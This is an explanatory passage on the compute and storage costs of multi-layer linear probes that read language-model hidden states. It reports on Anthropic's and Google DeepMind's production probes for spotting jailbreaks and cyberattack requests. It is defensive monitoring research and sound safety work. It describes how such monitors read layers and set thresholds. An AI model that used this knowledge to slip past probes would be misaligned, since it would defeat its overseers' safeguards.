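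### The cost of reading more layers

Running extra linear probes takes very little computation. A probe on one layer needs one multiplication and one addition per coordinate, so reading $L$ layers of $d$ coordinates takes about $2Ld$ operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic on detecting jailbreaks, puts this at 377,000 operations for a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion. (The estimate assumes 46 layers, while the deception study lists 62 for this model, but the correction would be tiny beside 8 billion.)

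Storage is a bigger problem. One hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. The table shows the storage for 10,000 training texts of 1,000 tokens each:

| Layers stored | Last token only | Every token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 MB | 82 GB |
| 5 | 410 MB | 410 GB |
| 32 | 2.6 GB | 2.6 TB |

A sweep of every layer fits on a laptop if the detector reads only the last token, but storing all the layers takes a lot of space if it reads every token. LayerMix needs all 32 layers during selection and only five afterwards.

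When in use, a linear detector can compute each layer's score as soon as the model produces the state, then keep only the score. Methods that let layers interact have to hold the states, or compressed versions of them, until the last one is ready. Ulanovski and colleagues gave every token at every layer its own node. The fully connected graph used up to 8.3 GB of GPU memory and ran out of memory on one task, while Cayley-Encoder used at most 0.27 GB. Keeping the tokens separate sometimes improved accuracy, which rose on an emotion task from 69.6% with averaged tokens to 89.7%.

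### What developers report about production probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read the hidden states of every token at one fixed layer "from the middle of the model". They say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that linear probes performed worse as they used fewer layers. The probes had to detect harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, with each probe's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Because these were test probes on known attacks, the result doesn't establish which layers Anthropic's deployed classifiers use.
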